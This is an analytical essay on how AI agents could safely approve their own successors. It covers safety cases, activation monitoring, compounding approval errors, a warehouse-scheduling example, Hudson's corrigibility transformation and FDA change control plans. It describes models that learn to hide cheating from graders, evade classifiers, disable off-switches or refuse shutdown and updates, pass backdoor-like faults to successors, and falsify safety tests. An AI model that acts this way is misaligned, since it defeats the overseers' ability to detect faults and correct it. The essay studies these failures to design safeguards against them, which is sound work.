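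The rule that graders must not read a model's reasoning is a condition on the training process, but it protects evidence about behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If a grader also reads it and marks the model down for admitting that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without admitting it. Clean reasoning would then no longer be evidence of good intentions. OpenAI has broken this rule by accident. It disclosed that graders had been able to read the reasoning during some of the training of recent models, and investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. It concluded that the exposure probably hadn't, and a reviewer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed. OpenAI knew to investigate only because there was a record of what the graders could read.

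Several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to take the argument seriously, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model.

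The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. They also leave out fine-tuning a model to imitate examples, which produced the effects in Betley et al. and Cloud et al. A developer could therefore follow every rule for a reinforcement learning run that started from a model already damaged by such fine-tuning. A complete argument would have to go back to the model's earliest training.

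Long (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubting that anyone yet knows how to apply safety engineering to very capable AI. Engineers first decide which parts of the world belong to the system and which to its surroundings, then argue that the system is safe in the conditions it was built for. Long thinks that doing this for an advanced AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems about how agents work. The difficulty seems real, because a training environment can have leaks its designers don't know about, so the model's influence may extend beyond the boundary they draw.

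OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its most capable models without live internet access. In effect, OpenAI doesn't yet treat a model's training as sufficient reason to trust the model.

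### Noticing that a training rationale has failed

A training rationale is useful to an approver only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. The developer should write these down before the run starts, because an explanation made up afterwards can seem to fit almost any result. For B, the agent might predict that errors will fall at about the same rate on every shift, and that estimates for blocked aisles will stay within 10 per cent of their old values. If B improves much faster on Tuesdays than on other days, it may be learning the supervisor's habits, and the agent can stop the run whatever B's overall score.

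Signs of misalignment can appear inside a network before they appear in its answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal feature that became more active in models with emergent misalignment. Small amounts of bad training data increased its activity, sometimes before test questions revealed any misalignment. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the models' behaviour, so a failure noticed early can take little training to repair.

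Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now uses classifiers to examine a model's activations at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If a breach of a critical boundary seems likely, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

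Such an alert can undermine the rationale for the training run. If the rationale was that training would teach the model to stay within its permissions, an attempt to break out is evidence against it, even if the sandbox holds. Blocking the action and continuing the run would not restore the reason for trusting the training. Training the model until the classifier stops raising alerts might not restore it either, because the model may only have learned to avoid detection, as a model can learn to hide its reasoning from a grader.

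An approver can also repeat the training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently under unusual conditions. That behaviour depended on chance, so no description of the training could have predicted it.

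Suppose the warehouse agent trains B five times, presenting the logs in a different random order each time. All five networks are about 4 per cent off on ordinary jobs. For moving pallets out of a flooded dock, they give 10, 14, 22, 31 and 45 minutes. The agent can see from this spread that the logs don't determine an answer, even if it doesn't know the right one, so its rationale can't cover floods. It can run the same comparison on a million invented situations, including many that no tester would think of, and keep B away from those where the five networks disagree.

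This method won't reveal a mistake that all five networks share. If staff routinely sign jobs off before they leave the aisle, every network trained on the logs will underestimate how long people stay there, and the five predictions will agree. To find that mistake, someone would have to time people in the aisle directly.

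## Approving one successor after another

If the warehouse agent installs B, B will take over the schedules and will also score the next proposed replacement, using its own retrained network. Whatever B approves will then score the one after that. A single false approval can therefore put a bad judge in charge of every later decision.

AI models already do part of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures concern the work of building models and do not cover the decision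 to approve them.

### The argument by induction

One argument for trusting a long series of successors has the form of a mathematical induction. Write $P(s)$ for "agent $s$ is aligned", meaning that it tries to do what people want. The argument has two premises:

$$P(s_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(s_n) \Rightarrow P(s_{n+1}) \;\text{ for every } n$$

If the first agent is aligned and each step preserves alignment, every agent in the series is aligned.

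The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses this argument in his proposal for amplification, a way to build capable agents from weaker ones. The process begins with a trustworthy person:

1. The person supervises the training of an AI agent, which is less capable than the person but much faster.
2. The person works on hard problems with the agent as an assistant, consulting it thousands of times. Together they are slow, but more capable than the person alone.
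3. This team supervises the training of a new fast agent, which replaces the old assistant, and the process returns to step 2.

The first premise concerns someone we can already observe, while the second covers every later step, including those where both agents are more capable than any human. In Christiano's scheme, the second premise requires that training under an aligned supervisor produce an aligned agent, even in situations unlike those in training, and that a team of aligned agents itself be aligned. A team may not be aligned even if each member is harmless. A delivery agent that sends one lorry down a quiet street to save two minutes causes no trouble, but a thousand copies that reason the same way would block the street.

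Christiano has not formalized the argument, and he warns that if each agent is only probably aligned, the chance of error may grow exponentially along the series. When Yudkowsky raised objections in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano agreed the difficulties were legitimate but thought other approaches to alignment would face them too.

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano gives a reason to expect the second premise to hold. Suppose an agent shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do. The value of a world with a given successor is another quantity to estimate, so the agent won't predictably overrate or underrate it. If the successor is too risky, the agent will recognize this and reject it. Christiano concludes that people can leave the problem of stable self-improvement to a capable, aligned agent instead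 of solving it beforehand.

This shows that the agent would choose about as well as we would. Whether that is good enough depends on how well anyone can judge a successor more capable than themselves. Christiano considers whether a careful agent might refuse so many changes that less careful competitors overtake it, but he expects an agent with human-level reasoning to be as good as people at engineering reliable systems.

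### Which properties survive every step

An agent may behave well only because it is too weak to do harm. Suppose the first agent uses 1 watt of electricity and each successor uses ten times as much as its predecessor. Nobody would object to the first few. The tenth successor would use 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. The early agents behaved acceptably, but nothing about the change from one agent to the next ensured that later agents would too.

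Christiano therefore uses a stronger definition of "aligned". An aligned agent must take no misaligned actions and must judge its successors, including their ability to judge later successors, in a way that preserves alignment. Alignment in this sense passes from each agent to the next almost automatically. The first premise becomes the difficult one to establish, because that requires showing that the first agent would judge well when assessing an agent unlike any it has met.

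Approximate preservation can also fail, because small losses compound. Suppose the warehouse agent approves any successor that allows people at least 98 per cent as long to leave an aisle as its predecessor did. Each change would look small, but after 50 generations people could have only $0.98^{50}$, or 36 per cent, of the original time, even if every judge followed the rule correctly. A 60-second allowance could shrink to 22 seconds. To prevent this, each judge has to compare its successor with the first agent instead of with itself.

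Some exact properties do pass from each agent to the next. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concerns agents that rewrite their harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools and files. It recommends that a modified harness never have broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent. If every change obeys this rule, no descendant can have more access than the first agent. This is a good example of transformation authorization, because checking the rule doesn't require predicting the successor's behaviour. The rule doesn't prevent a descendant from misusing access that the first agent already had.

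### How errors add up

Suppose that in each generation there is a chance $p$ that the predecessor approves a bad successor, regardless of what happened before. The chance of no false approvals in $n$ generations is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 100 generations is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 36.6 \text{ per cent}$$

If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, the chance is $0.999^{100}$, or 90.5 per cent.

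The chance of avoiding any false approvals depends heavily on the number of generations. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of a million changes in a row. A 90 per cent chance of making that many independent changes without a false approval would require an error rate of about one in ten million per change. Christiano thinks "tens" of changes is more realistic once AI does most of the work of designing AI. Ten changes that each make the work 30 per cent more efficient multiply its efficiency by $1.3^{10}$, or nearly 14, which would soon make the earlier work obsolete. Over ten generations, an error rate of 1 per cent leaves a 90.4 per cent chance of no false approvals.

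Developers can reduce the number of approvals by collecting small changes and approving them as one package. Christiano estimates that waiting for a 30 per cent gain would slow progress by less than a quarter. The error rate may be higher for a large package than for a small edit, but he argues that related changes tend to fail together, so the risks don't simply add up.

There is a trade-off here, because a bigger improvement also puts the successor further beyond its judge. Suppose each approval carries a fixed risk of 0.1 per cent, and making the whole improvement in one jump adds a further 10 per cent. If halving a jump quarters the added risk, then $k$ equal steps have a total risk of roughly

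$$0.1k + \frac{10}{k} \text{ per cent}$$

In this invented example, the risk is about 10 per cent with either one step or a hundred, but 2 per cent with ten. Whenever both kinds of risk are present, the safest series probably has an intermediate number of steps.

The calculation also changes if errors are not independent, or if the judge gets better or worse.

| Chance of a false approval in each generation | Chance of none in 100 generations |
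|---|---|
| 1 per cent, independent | 36.6 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent, independent | 90.5 per cent |
| 1 per cent, caused entirely by a blind spot that either affects every generation or none | 99 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent at first, growing by a twentieth each generation | About 7 per cent |
| 1 per cent at first, shrinking by a twentieth each generation | About 82 per cent |

The blind spot has the same average error rate as the first row, but the errors all fall in the same unlucky series. More generally, if $p$ is uncertain but stays the same for every generation, then

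$$\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n] \ge (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^n$$

so errors with a shared cause make a clean series more likely than independent errors at the same average rate. If the series does have the blind spot, however, no later judge will notice the damage.

Within one generation, shared errors make a bad successor more likely to pass. Three checkers that each miss 10 per cent of bad successors will all miss the same one only 0.1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but they can all miss it 10 per cent of the time if they share a blind spot. Three copies of one model may therefore be little better than one copy.

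A judge's error rate may grow because its successors become harder to understand, or because of the exponential deterioration that Tětek and colleagues found possible in imperfect optimizers. The rate may shrink if greater capability makes each successor a better judge. In the last row of the table, the chance of a clean series stays at about 82 per cent even if the series never ends, because errors become rare fast enough. A judge could also reduce false approvals by rejecting more changes, but this may lead to stasis.

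So far, a false approval has been permanent. Suppose instead that in every generation there is a chance $r$ that someone notices a bad successor and replaces it with a good one. If $g_n$ is the chance that the agent in generation $n$ is good, then

$$g_{n+1} = (1-p)\,g_n + r\,(1-g_n)$$

and over time $g_n$ approaches $r/(p+r)$. With $p$ at 1 per cent and $r$ at 20 per cent, the hundredth agent has a 95 per cent chance of being good, compared with 36.6 per cent without repair. A bad agent would still be in charge for five generations on average, and repair can't undo what it does in that time.

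Christiano is optimistic about repair because earlier versions can watch their successors work. He worries most about faults that lead a successor to hide them, but thinks an ordinary programming mistake is unlikely to cause this concealment while leaving everything else almost as intended. If such a fault does occur, $r$ may fall to zero. Giving a successor authority for only a limited time is one way to keep repair possible.

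### Measuring drift from the first agent

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure gradual change over a series of improvements. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, 63 programming problems, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Their program assessed each answer's quality, checked it against a list of constraints and prompted the model to improve it, for up to 20 cycles.

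They compared each answer with the model's first one, so small changes could not escape notice by accumulating slowly. Their Goal Drift Index combines four differences, each written $\Delta$:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

The second term measures how the spread of recent answers has shifted, and the third covers things like length and layout. The weights were set using a few tasks on which people had judged whether the answers had drifted. The process was supposed to stop if the index passed 0.44. The base model and the randomness setting for its answers stayed the same throughout. The paper describes no retraining, so apparently only the prompt and the answer changed between cycles.

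| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 broken constraints in the truthfulness tasks, 91 involved invented information and 48 involved overconfidence. Average drift on these tasks was well below the limit, so a low average doesn't mean the answers were acceptable.

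The index measures how different an answer is, not how harmful it is. Correcting a bad mistake may change an answer's meaning a lot, while deleting "not" from a safety instruction may hardly change the score. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that if the first model is misaligned, staying close to it preserves the misalignment.

The experiment had no comparison group without the safeguards, so it can't show that they kept the drift low. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another. It is most useful as an example of how to compare successors against a fixed starting point, but it provides little evidence about agents that retrain themselves or build replacements.

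### Changing the improvement procedure

The induction holds only if the second premise stays true from one generation to the next. Evidence for that premise usually comes from a particular improvement procedure. If a successor changes the procedure, the old evidence no longer applies, even if the successor works perfectly.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* illustrates the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested code. The agent can add an instruction to its prompt to run tests before submitting code, which changes how it does its work. It can change the rule that selects its training examples, so that they include more corrected mistakes of this kind. Or it can change the procedure that revises such rules, for instance by searching among several candidate rules instead of adjusting one rule according to the number of failures. This last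 change affects how the agent makes all its later improvements.

In the survey, the evidence required depends on the claim. To show that one update helped, a developer can compare the agent before and after it. To show that the benefit lasts, the developer must check that later successors inherit the update, use it and still meet the original requirements. To show that a new improvement procedure is better, the developer has to compare the changes it produces with those the old procedure would have produced. For example, two copies of the same agent could each go through ten rounds of improvement with the same budget, one under each procedure. The developer would have to score both on the same outside tests, since a procedure that also changes the tests can raise the scores without improving anything.

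The survey found that studies of revised procedures mostly measure gains in capability. They less often examine whether the agent still obeys its constraints and whether people can still intervene. Someone applying the 1 per cent calculation to a system that rewrites its own procedure therefore has little evidence for any particular error rate.

A fault can enter through the procedure and remain, as the insecure instruction did in Hyperagents. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that the instruction appeared within five generations in both runs with contaminated tests, while runs with clean tests produced only harmless improvements. The instruction remained after a later switch to clean tests.

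The fault most likely remained because the later tests gave no advantage to removing it. The insecure code still solved the tasks, so a score based on solving them would not distinguish it from secure code. In the repair calculation, $r$ was close to zero for this fault, although the system continued to test and improve itself. A test for insecure code could have found it.

The paper's title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run, and Thompson described one that secretly adds a back door to each new version of itself. The back door does not appear in the new version's source code, so nobody can find it by reading that code. Similarly, an agent that controls how its successor is built can pass on a fault that nobody can find in the successor's design.

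*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends keeping the tests and logs where the agent can't alter them. This would preserve a record of when the bad instruction appeared and prevent a successor from lowering the standard for its own replacement. It would not have kept the fault out in this case, because the tests were already contaminated.

### Passing corrigibility to successors

Successors are easier to repair if they accept correction. An agent is corrigible if its goal gives it no reason to avoid proper correction or shutdown. Corrigibility might be a better property to pass along than a complete set of human values, which an early agent may be too limited to learn. But most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction, as the realistic agent's did.

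*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, shows how to remove this reason. The agent gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost. For each action, it predicts how much it would achieve under its original goal if it refused. It then receives that predicted amount as its reward immediately, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting:

$$R(s, a, \text{accept}) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta, \qquad R(s, a, \text{refuse}) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse})$$

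Here $Q$ is the predicted achievement and $\delta$ is the bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, but it can still plan ahead because the prediction covers the long term.

Suppose a task is worth 10, disabling the off-switch carries a penalty of 2, and someone will try to stop the agent before it finishes. With a bonus of 1, the values are as follows.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
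|---|---|---|
| Does the task and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Does the task and agrees to stop | 0 | 11 |
| Disables the switch and would refuse to stop | 8 | 8 |
| Disables the switch but would agree to stop | 8 | 9 |

The agent refuses to stop under the original goal but agrees to under the transformed one. The transformed goal gives it no reason to disable the switch, because its reward is already calculated as if nobody will interrupt it.

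Hudson's recursive version lets an agent refuse updates to every agent it creates and to all their descendants. An update to a descendant needs the approval of that descendant and all its predecessors. When the first agent decides what to build, it values a corrigible successor as though nobody would ever update it, so resisting updates doesn't make a successor more valuable to it. The agent also receives a penalty for creating an agent that isn't recursively corrigible, large enough to outweigh any gain from doing so.

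Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible, but the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create unsuitable agents. Making that list would require solving much of the original problem. If the list omits an action, the agent may favour that action because it avoids the penalty. Designers would also have to decide what counts as creating an agent. Writing a script that trains a new model probably should count, but writing a short script might not.

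Two experiments test the basic transformation in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In the first, an agent has to cross a square where it receives a proper shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. It can refuse the signal or press a button beforehand to disable it. Agents with transformed goals accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in the two versions where a proper signal was possible, about as often as the signal arrived. Ordinary agents and agents that received an extra reward for shutting down accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs. Agents that could not refuse often learned to disable the signal beforehand instead, pressing the button in about 80 per cent of runs in one version.

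In the second experiment, agents collected fruit and could receive an update that would make them leave unripe fruit alone. Agents with transformed goals accepted 95 to 98 per cent of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted about 5 per cent. A large reward for accepting also worked well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce.

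Both experiments used small neural networks and clearly marked signals for proper updates. Neither let an agent create another agent, so only the proof supports the claim that corrigibility can pass to successors.

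## Using both tests in one approval procedure

A predecessor could approve fewer bad successors by requiring every candidate to pass both tests. This only helps if the transformation test checks something the behavioural test doesn't.

### Are the tests distinct?

Suppose the warehouse owner bans any planner that can write to the evaluator's files. Her reason is probably that such a planner might corrupt the evaluator. If she expected these planners to do no harm, she would have no reason to ban them. Most rules about changes seem to work this way. People admit a class of changes because they expect the resulting successors to behave well, so the transformation test looks like a forecast about many successors at once.

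That explains well where such rules come from, but not what the agent does when it applies one. A speed limit is based on predictions about accidents, but an officer can stop a speeding driver without predicting whether that driver would have crashed. The rule and the forecast can also lead to different decisions. If the agent has excellent evidence that a planner will never touch the evaluator's files, the behavioural rule may approve it while the ban still rejects it.

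The owner could make an exception for that planner, then for every other harmless one, until the ban covered only planners that do harm. The ban would then exclude the same planners that a perfect forecast would identify as harmful. So if good outcomes are the only reason for a rule, the rule is worth having only because forecasts are unreliable or take a lot of resources.

Other requirements may not depend on outcomes at all. According to the *Axionic Agency FAQ*, an agent that loses its kernel stops being an agent rather than breaking a rule. But an agent seems able to evaluate a future in which it has lost its kernel. The FAQ also partly bases a rule against harming other agents on a forecast that agents which preserve options for future agents will outcompete those that don't.

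The example of people's rights shows more clearly that some transformation requirements don't depend on any forecast of behaviour. Suppose someone trained B on the staff's medical records without their consent. The owner can reject B for that reason even if she expects it to be the best scheduler available. Similarly, the checker that rejected one of two identical successors because of its origin was checking who had authority, not who would do the job well. But meeting these requirements is not evidence of good behaviour, since a version of B trained with everyone's consent could still underestimate how long it takes to clear an aisle.

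A fixed rule also protects the agent from being talked into a mistake. Suppose the agent listens to arguments for exceptions and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the bad ones. If its errors are independent, a proposer who tries 50 bad arguments will get at least one accepted with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64 \text{ per cent}$$

If the agent doesn't consider exceptions, the number of attempts makes no difference.

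Under this rule, the agent will also ignore good arguments. An exception for B would gain 20 if B is sound (130 instead of A's 110) and lose 610 if B is faulty (−500 instead of 110), so it is worth making only if the chance that B is sound exceeds $610/630$, or 96.8 per cent. The agent should estimate that chance from how often arguments that seemed this convincing have turned out to be right, and few judges have a record good enough to meet the threshold. A proposer could still try to get the rule changed, but the owner can make that harder by requiring more people to agree and by applying new rules only to later candidates.

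The argument from persuasion depends on a forecast of the judge's mistakes, not of the successor's behaviour. The two tests are therefore different ways of deciding, even when both are used in the hope of good results. The value of combining them depends on whether they give wrong results for different successors.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 candidates are bad. Behavioural tests pass 20 per cent of the bad ones and 95 per cent of the good ones. A second check, on the kind of change, rejects whatever it can't confirm, and passes 30 per cent of the bad ones and 60 per cent of the good ones. The last column uses the figures for B to compare each approval with installing A. Each good successor gains 20 (130 instead of 110), and each bad one loses 610 (−500 instead of 110).

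| Checks | Bad ones approved | Good ones approved | Share that are bad | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10 per cent | −43,000 |
| Behavioural tests | 20 | 855 | 2.3 per cent | 4,900 |
| Both, with independent errors | 6 | 513 | 1.2 per cent | 6,600 |
| Both, if the second passes every bad candidate that the tests missed | 20 | 513 | 3.8 per cent | −1,940 |

If the tests and the second check make independent errors, the second check halves the share of bad successors among those approved, which is worth losing 342 good ones. If their errors overlap completely, the second check catches no bad successors that the tests missed but still rejects the 342 good ones, so the share of bad successors rises. In that case, the predecessor would have done better to approve no successors.

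The break-even point lies between these cases. Let $c$ be the proportion of the 20 remaining bad candidates that the second check passes. The share of bad successors is then

$$\frac{20c}{20c + 513}$$

which is lower than 2.3 per cent only if $c$ is below 0.6. This is the rate at which the check passes good candidates. A second check therefore makes an approval more trustworthy only if it rejects the bad candidates that got through the tests more often than it rejects good ones. Its average record on all bad candidates doesn't settle this.

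Adding more checks with the same blind spot raises the share of bad successors among those approved. If the predecessor added two more, each passing 60 per cent of the remaining good candidates, it would still approve 20 bad successors but only about 185 good ones. The share of bad successors would be 9.8 per cent, almost what it was with no checks. Whether the checks make independent errors therefore matters more than how many checks there are.

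Repeating one check has a similar limit. Lu considers a randomised checker that gives its usual verdict on each case at least two-thirds of the time. The probability that the majority of $N$ independent runs differs from the usual verdict is at most $e^{-N/18}$, or about 0.4 per cent for 101 runs. Repetition therefore reduces random error, but if the usual verdict is wrong, it makes the majority more likely to return that wrong verdict. Lu adds that repeated calls to a language model may not be independent, and that agreement among them doesn't justify trusting the model as a judge.

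Behavioural and transformation tests may err in different places. A rule about changes would have stopped agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine despite its perfect score, while a trial could reveal frozen food left on a warm dock, which such a rule would miss. But both tests will miss a flood if the same person designed them and never thought of floods. They may also fail together if one language model carries out both, or if the successor has information about how both work.

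The predecessor can measure the overlap by planting candidates that it knows to be bad. Of 200 planted candidates, about 40 should pass the behavioural tests. If the errors are independent, about 12 of those 40 will also pass the second check. If 24 or more do, the second check isn't making approvals any safer. This method covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant, so the overlap could be greater for unforeseen faults.

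### A procedure in five steps

The owner should first state what every successor must preserve, before she sees any candidates, so that nobody can shape the requirements around a favourite. For the warehouse, the requirements might include the rule about people and forklifts, a definition of "aisle", at least 60 seconds for people to leave one, and obedience to a stop signal. The requirements are too vague if two careful readers disagree about whether a change meets them, and incomplete if a successor meets them all and people still object to what it does.

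The agent then excludes inadmissible changes. Lu proves that moving a check from the stage that admits a record to the final checker doesn't alter which tasks the system accepts. Similarly, if each test's verdicts are fixed, the order of the tests doesn't affect which candidates pass both. But exclusion should come first because it often doesn't require running an unapproved candidate. The rule is too loose if an approved successor alters something the rule protected. To find out whether it is too strict, the agent can try a sample of the rejected candidates in isolation and see whether nearly all of them are good.

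Next, the agent tests the remaining candidates, mainly to find faults that nobody thought to exclude. If a successor does much worse in use than in testing, the tests were inadequate. For instance, if it was late with 1 per cent of orders in the tests but 4 per cent in its first month of use, the tests probably left out some common situation.

A successor that passes should start with limited authority. This reduces the harm from a mistake, but it reduces the benefit as well. If B handles a fifth of the docks for one week of the year, its possible gain and loss are both about $1/260$ as large, so a trial with a 5 per cent chance of a fault still has a negative expected value. The trial is worthwhile because of what the agent learns. Suppose a faulty B would reveal itself during the week with probability 80 per cent. After a clean week, the chance of a fault falls to

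$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95} \approx 1 \text{ per cent}$$

which is low enough to install B everywhere. Installing B throughout the warehouse at once would be worth 11.5 less than installing A. Running A everywhere else during the trial, then extending B only if the week is clean, is worth about 12.6 more than A alone. This assumes that the harm is proportional to the docks and the time, which isn't true of an injury. The 80 per cent would also be far too high for a fault that appears only in a flood. Limits have failed if the successor gets anything done outside them, even something useful.

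Finally, the owner sets the conditions for reversal before the successor starts work, because once people depend on the successor, they have reasons to explain away bad results. The old agent must remain in working order, and the successor must not control the records that would trigger the reversal. A rehearsal on a quiet Sunday can show whether the old agent is able to take back the docks. If it fails then, it would probably fail in an emergency too.

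### Applying the procedure to A, B and C

| Step | A (faster planner) | B (retrained network) | C (new planner, rewritten evaluator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Passes if it runs in isolation and can only output schedules | Passes if it learned only from scanner times and the evaluator keeps its old network | Fails as a package, but the planner can continue alone |
| Test | Replay past orders and let workers review a week of schedules | Use fresh days and blocked aisles, and compare several training runs | Give both evaluators the same schedules and examine every disagreement |
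| Limit | All docks, renewed weekly | Docks 1 to 4 for a week | The new evaluator runs beside the old one and decides nothing |
| Reverse | If late orders rise, or it tries to write outside its process | If people need 10 per cent longer to leave an aisle than it predicted, or a dock floods | If the owner finds a disagreement she can't justify |

The owner will probably approve planner A unless the tests reveal a fault. If A's schedules leave frozen food on a warm dock, she should add temperature to her requirements before considering another planner.

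The procedure admits B under a weaker condition than the strict kernel test, which rejected it. The evaluator keeps a copy of the old network, so B can affect the schedules but not the judgment of later successors. Since the old network may penalize B for being right, the agent should score B during the trial by the times the scanners record. The owner accepts some risk, because the trial provides evidence instead of a proof. If a scheduling error could kill someone within the week, she should add a physical safeguard, such as a gate that locks forklifts out of an occupied aisle, or refuse B.

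With C, the owner has to decide what she wants the evaluator to do. Suppose the two evaluators give different results for 12 of 1,000 schedules, and all 12 put a person and a forklift at opposite ends of a long aisle. She can see that the new code has changed the meaning of "aisle" and decide whether to allow it. If she does, she is revising the requirements as well as approving a successor. C would also be hard to reverse once its evaluator was in use, because that evaluator might already have approved other successors. Removing C would then mean removing those successors and anything they had approved.

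### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a device, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes to a device that uses AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for the changes with the device, and the FDA reviews both together.

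The plan lists the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change needs no new application if the plan lists it and the manufacturer carries it out exactly as the plan prescribes. A listed change that misses its pass mark does not qualify for this exemption, and neither does an unlisted change with excellent results. The FDA therefore uses both tests. The list of changes is a transformation test, but the FDA accepts the list partly because of the assessment of benefits and risks, so in this case the class of admissible changes does depend on a forecast.

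Under the guidance, the changes in a plan must generally stay within the device's intended use. For example, a manufacturer could retrain software that monitors patients to give fewer false alarms, but could not use the plan to add a claim that the software predicts something new. A tool that examines skin lesions could start working with more smartphones if their cameras met a minimum standard, but the plan could not cover adding heat imaging or offering the tool directly to patients.

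Several other requirements match steps in the warehouse procedure. The manufacturer has to keep test data separate from training data and confirm that a change hasn't damaged features it wasn't supposed to affect. The manufacturer also has to monitor the device in use and say in advance what would trigger a return to an earlier version. Most changes to the plan need a new application, so a manufacturer can't loosen the pass marks and then approve a change under them.

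The rules also offer some protection against gradual drift. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the earlier one as it was before any changes under the plan. A changed version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA clears it separately.

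Even so, a series of individually acceptable changes might together produce a device that the FDA would have questioned. Brown and Szewczyk note that the manufacturer must assess the changes in combination as well as individually, but it does this before making them. In the 2024 version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which has since been replaced, the FDA said that it would ask for a summary of past changes when a manufacturer applied for another one, but that it did not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The same version allowed the FDA to authorize a device without its plan if the plan still had problems. This option is useful for any predecessor, because it may have enough evidence to trust a successor's work but not its choice of later successors.

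A 2022 US law explicitly authorized the FDA to accept these plans, and in August 2026 an international forum of device regulators finalized principles for adopting them elsewhere, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The plans are a better model for B than for a general-purpose agent. A skin-lesion tool has a narrow intended use, so a reviewer can tell when a change goes beyond it. The manufacturer runs the tests itself, but an outside body sets the terms, and selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal. An agent that approves its own successors has no such regulator unless someone provides one.

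### Handing AI research over to AI agents

AI developers may face a harder version of the decision when their agents do most of the research and people can no longer follow it. Someone may still approve each result, but would not notice if the agents were falsifying their safety tests. One proposal for deciding when to hand over the work compares the agents with the people they would replace. People also make mistakes and leak secrets, so keeping them in charge isn't necessarily safer.

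Under this proposal, the agents must be more capable than those people at everything the task requires, and at least as trustworthy. A developer can test capability fairly directly. For example, it could leave a year of AI safety research out of an agent's training data and see whether the agent rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness, which here means that the agents are about as safe as they appear, is harder to establish. The agents' work could take people years, so no practical test would resemble all of it.

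The proposal handles this by limiting the size of each step. If an agent behaves well in tests and the next task is similar, it will probably behave well there too, unless it was pretending to pass the tests. The developer therefore has to rule out pretence and make sure the first task is close to the tests. The agents then design harder tests as their work gets harder. The proposal compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one. Nobody knows whether alignment works like this. The proposal's answer is that capable agents could investigate the question as well as people could.

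This is a looser combination than the FDA's. It has no list of admissible changes, but it does restrict them. A step that takes the agents far beyond what their tests covered is unacceptable, however well they scored. It also limits what the agents can do. In one arrangement, several models monitor each other, and some send the monitors fake attacks that look real. If a monitor stops reporting attacks, the others soon notice. Four models would have to stop doing their jobs at almost the same time for the failure to stay hidden.

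A bad argument that persuades one copy of a model could persuade all four, whereas a person reading it might have objected. The proposal therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with each other than with human failures. Training the models on different data may help, but developers would have to measure whether it does.

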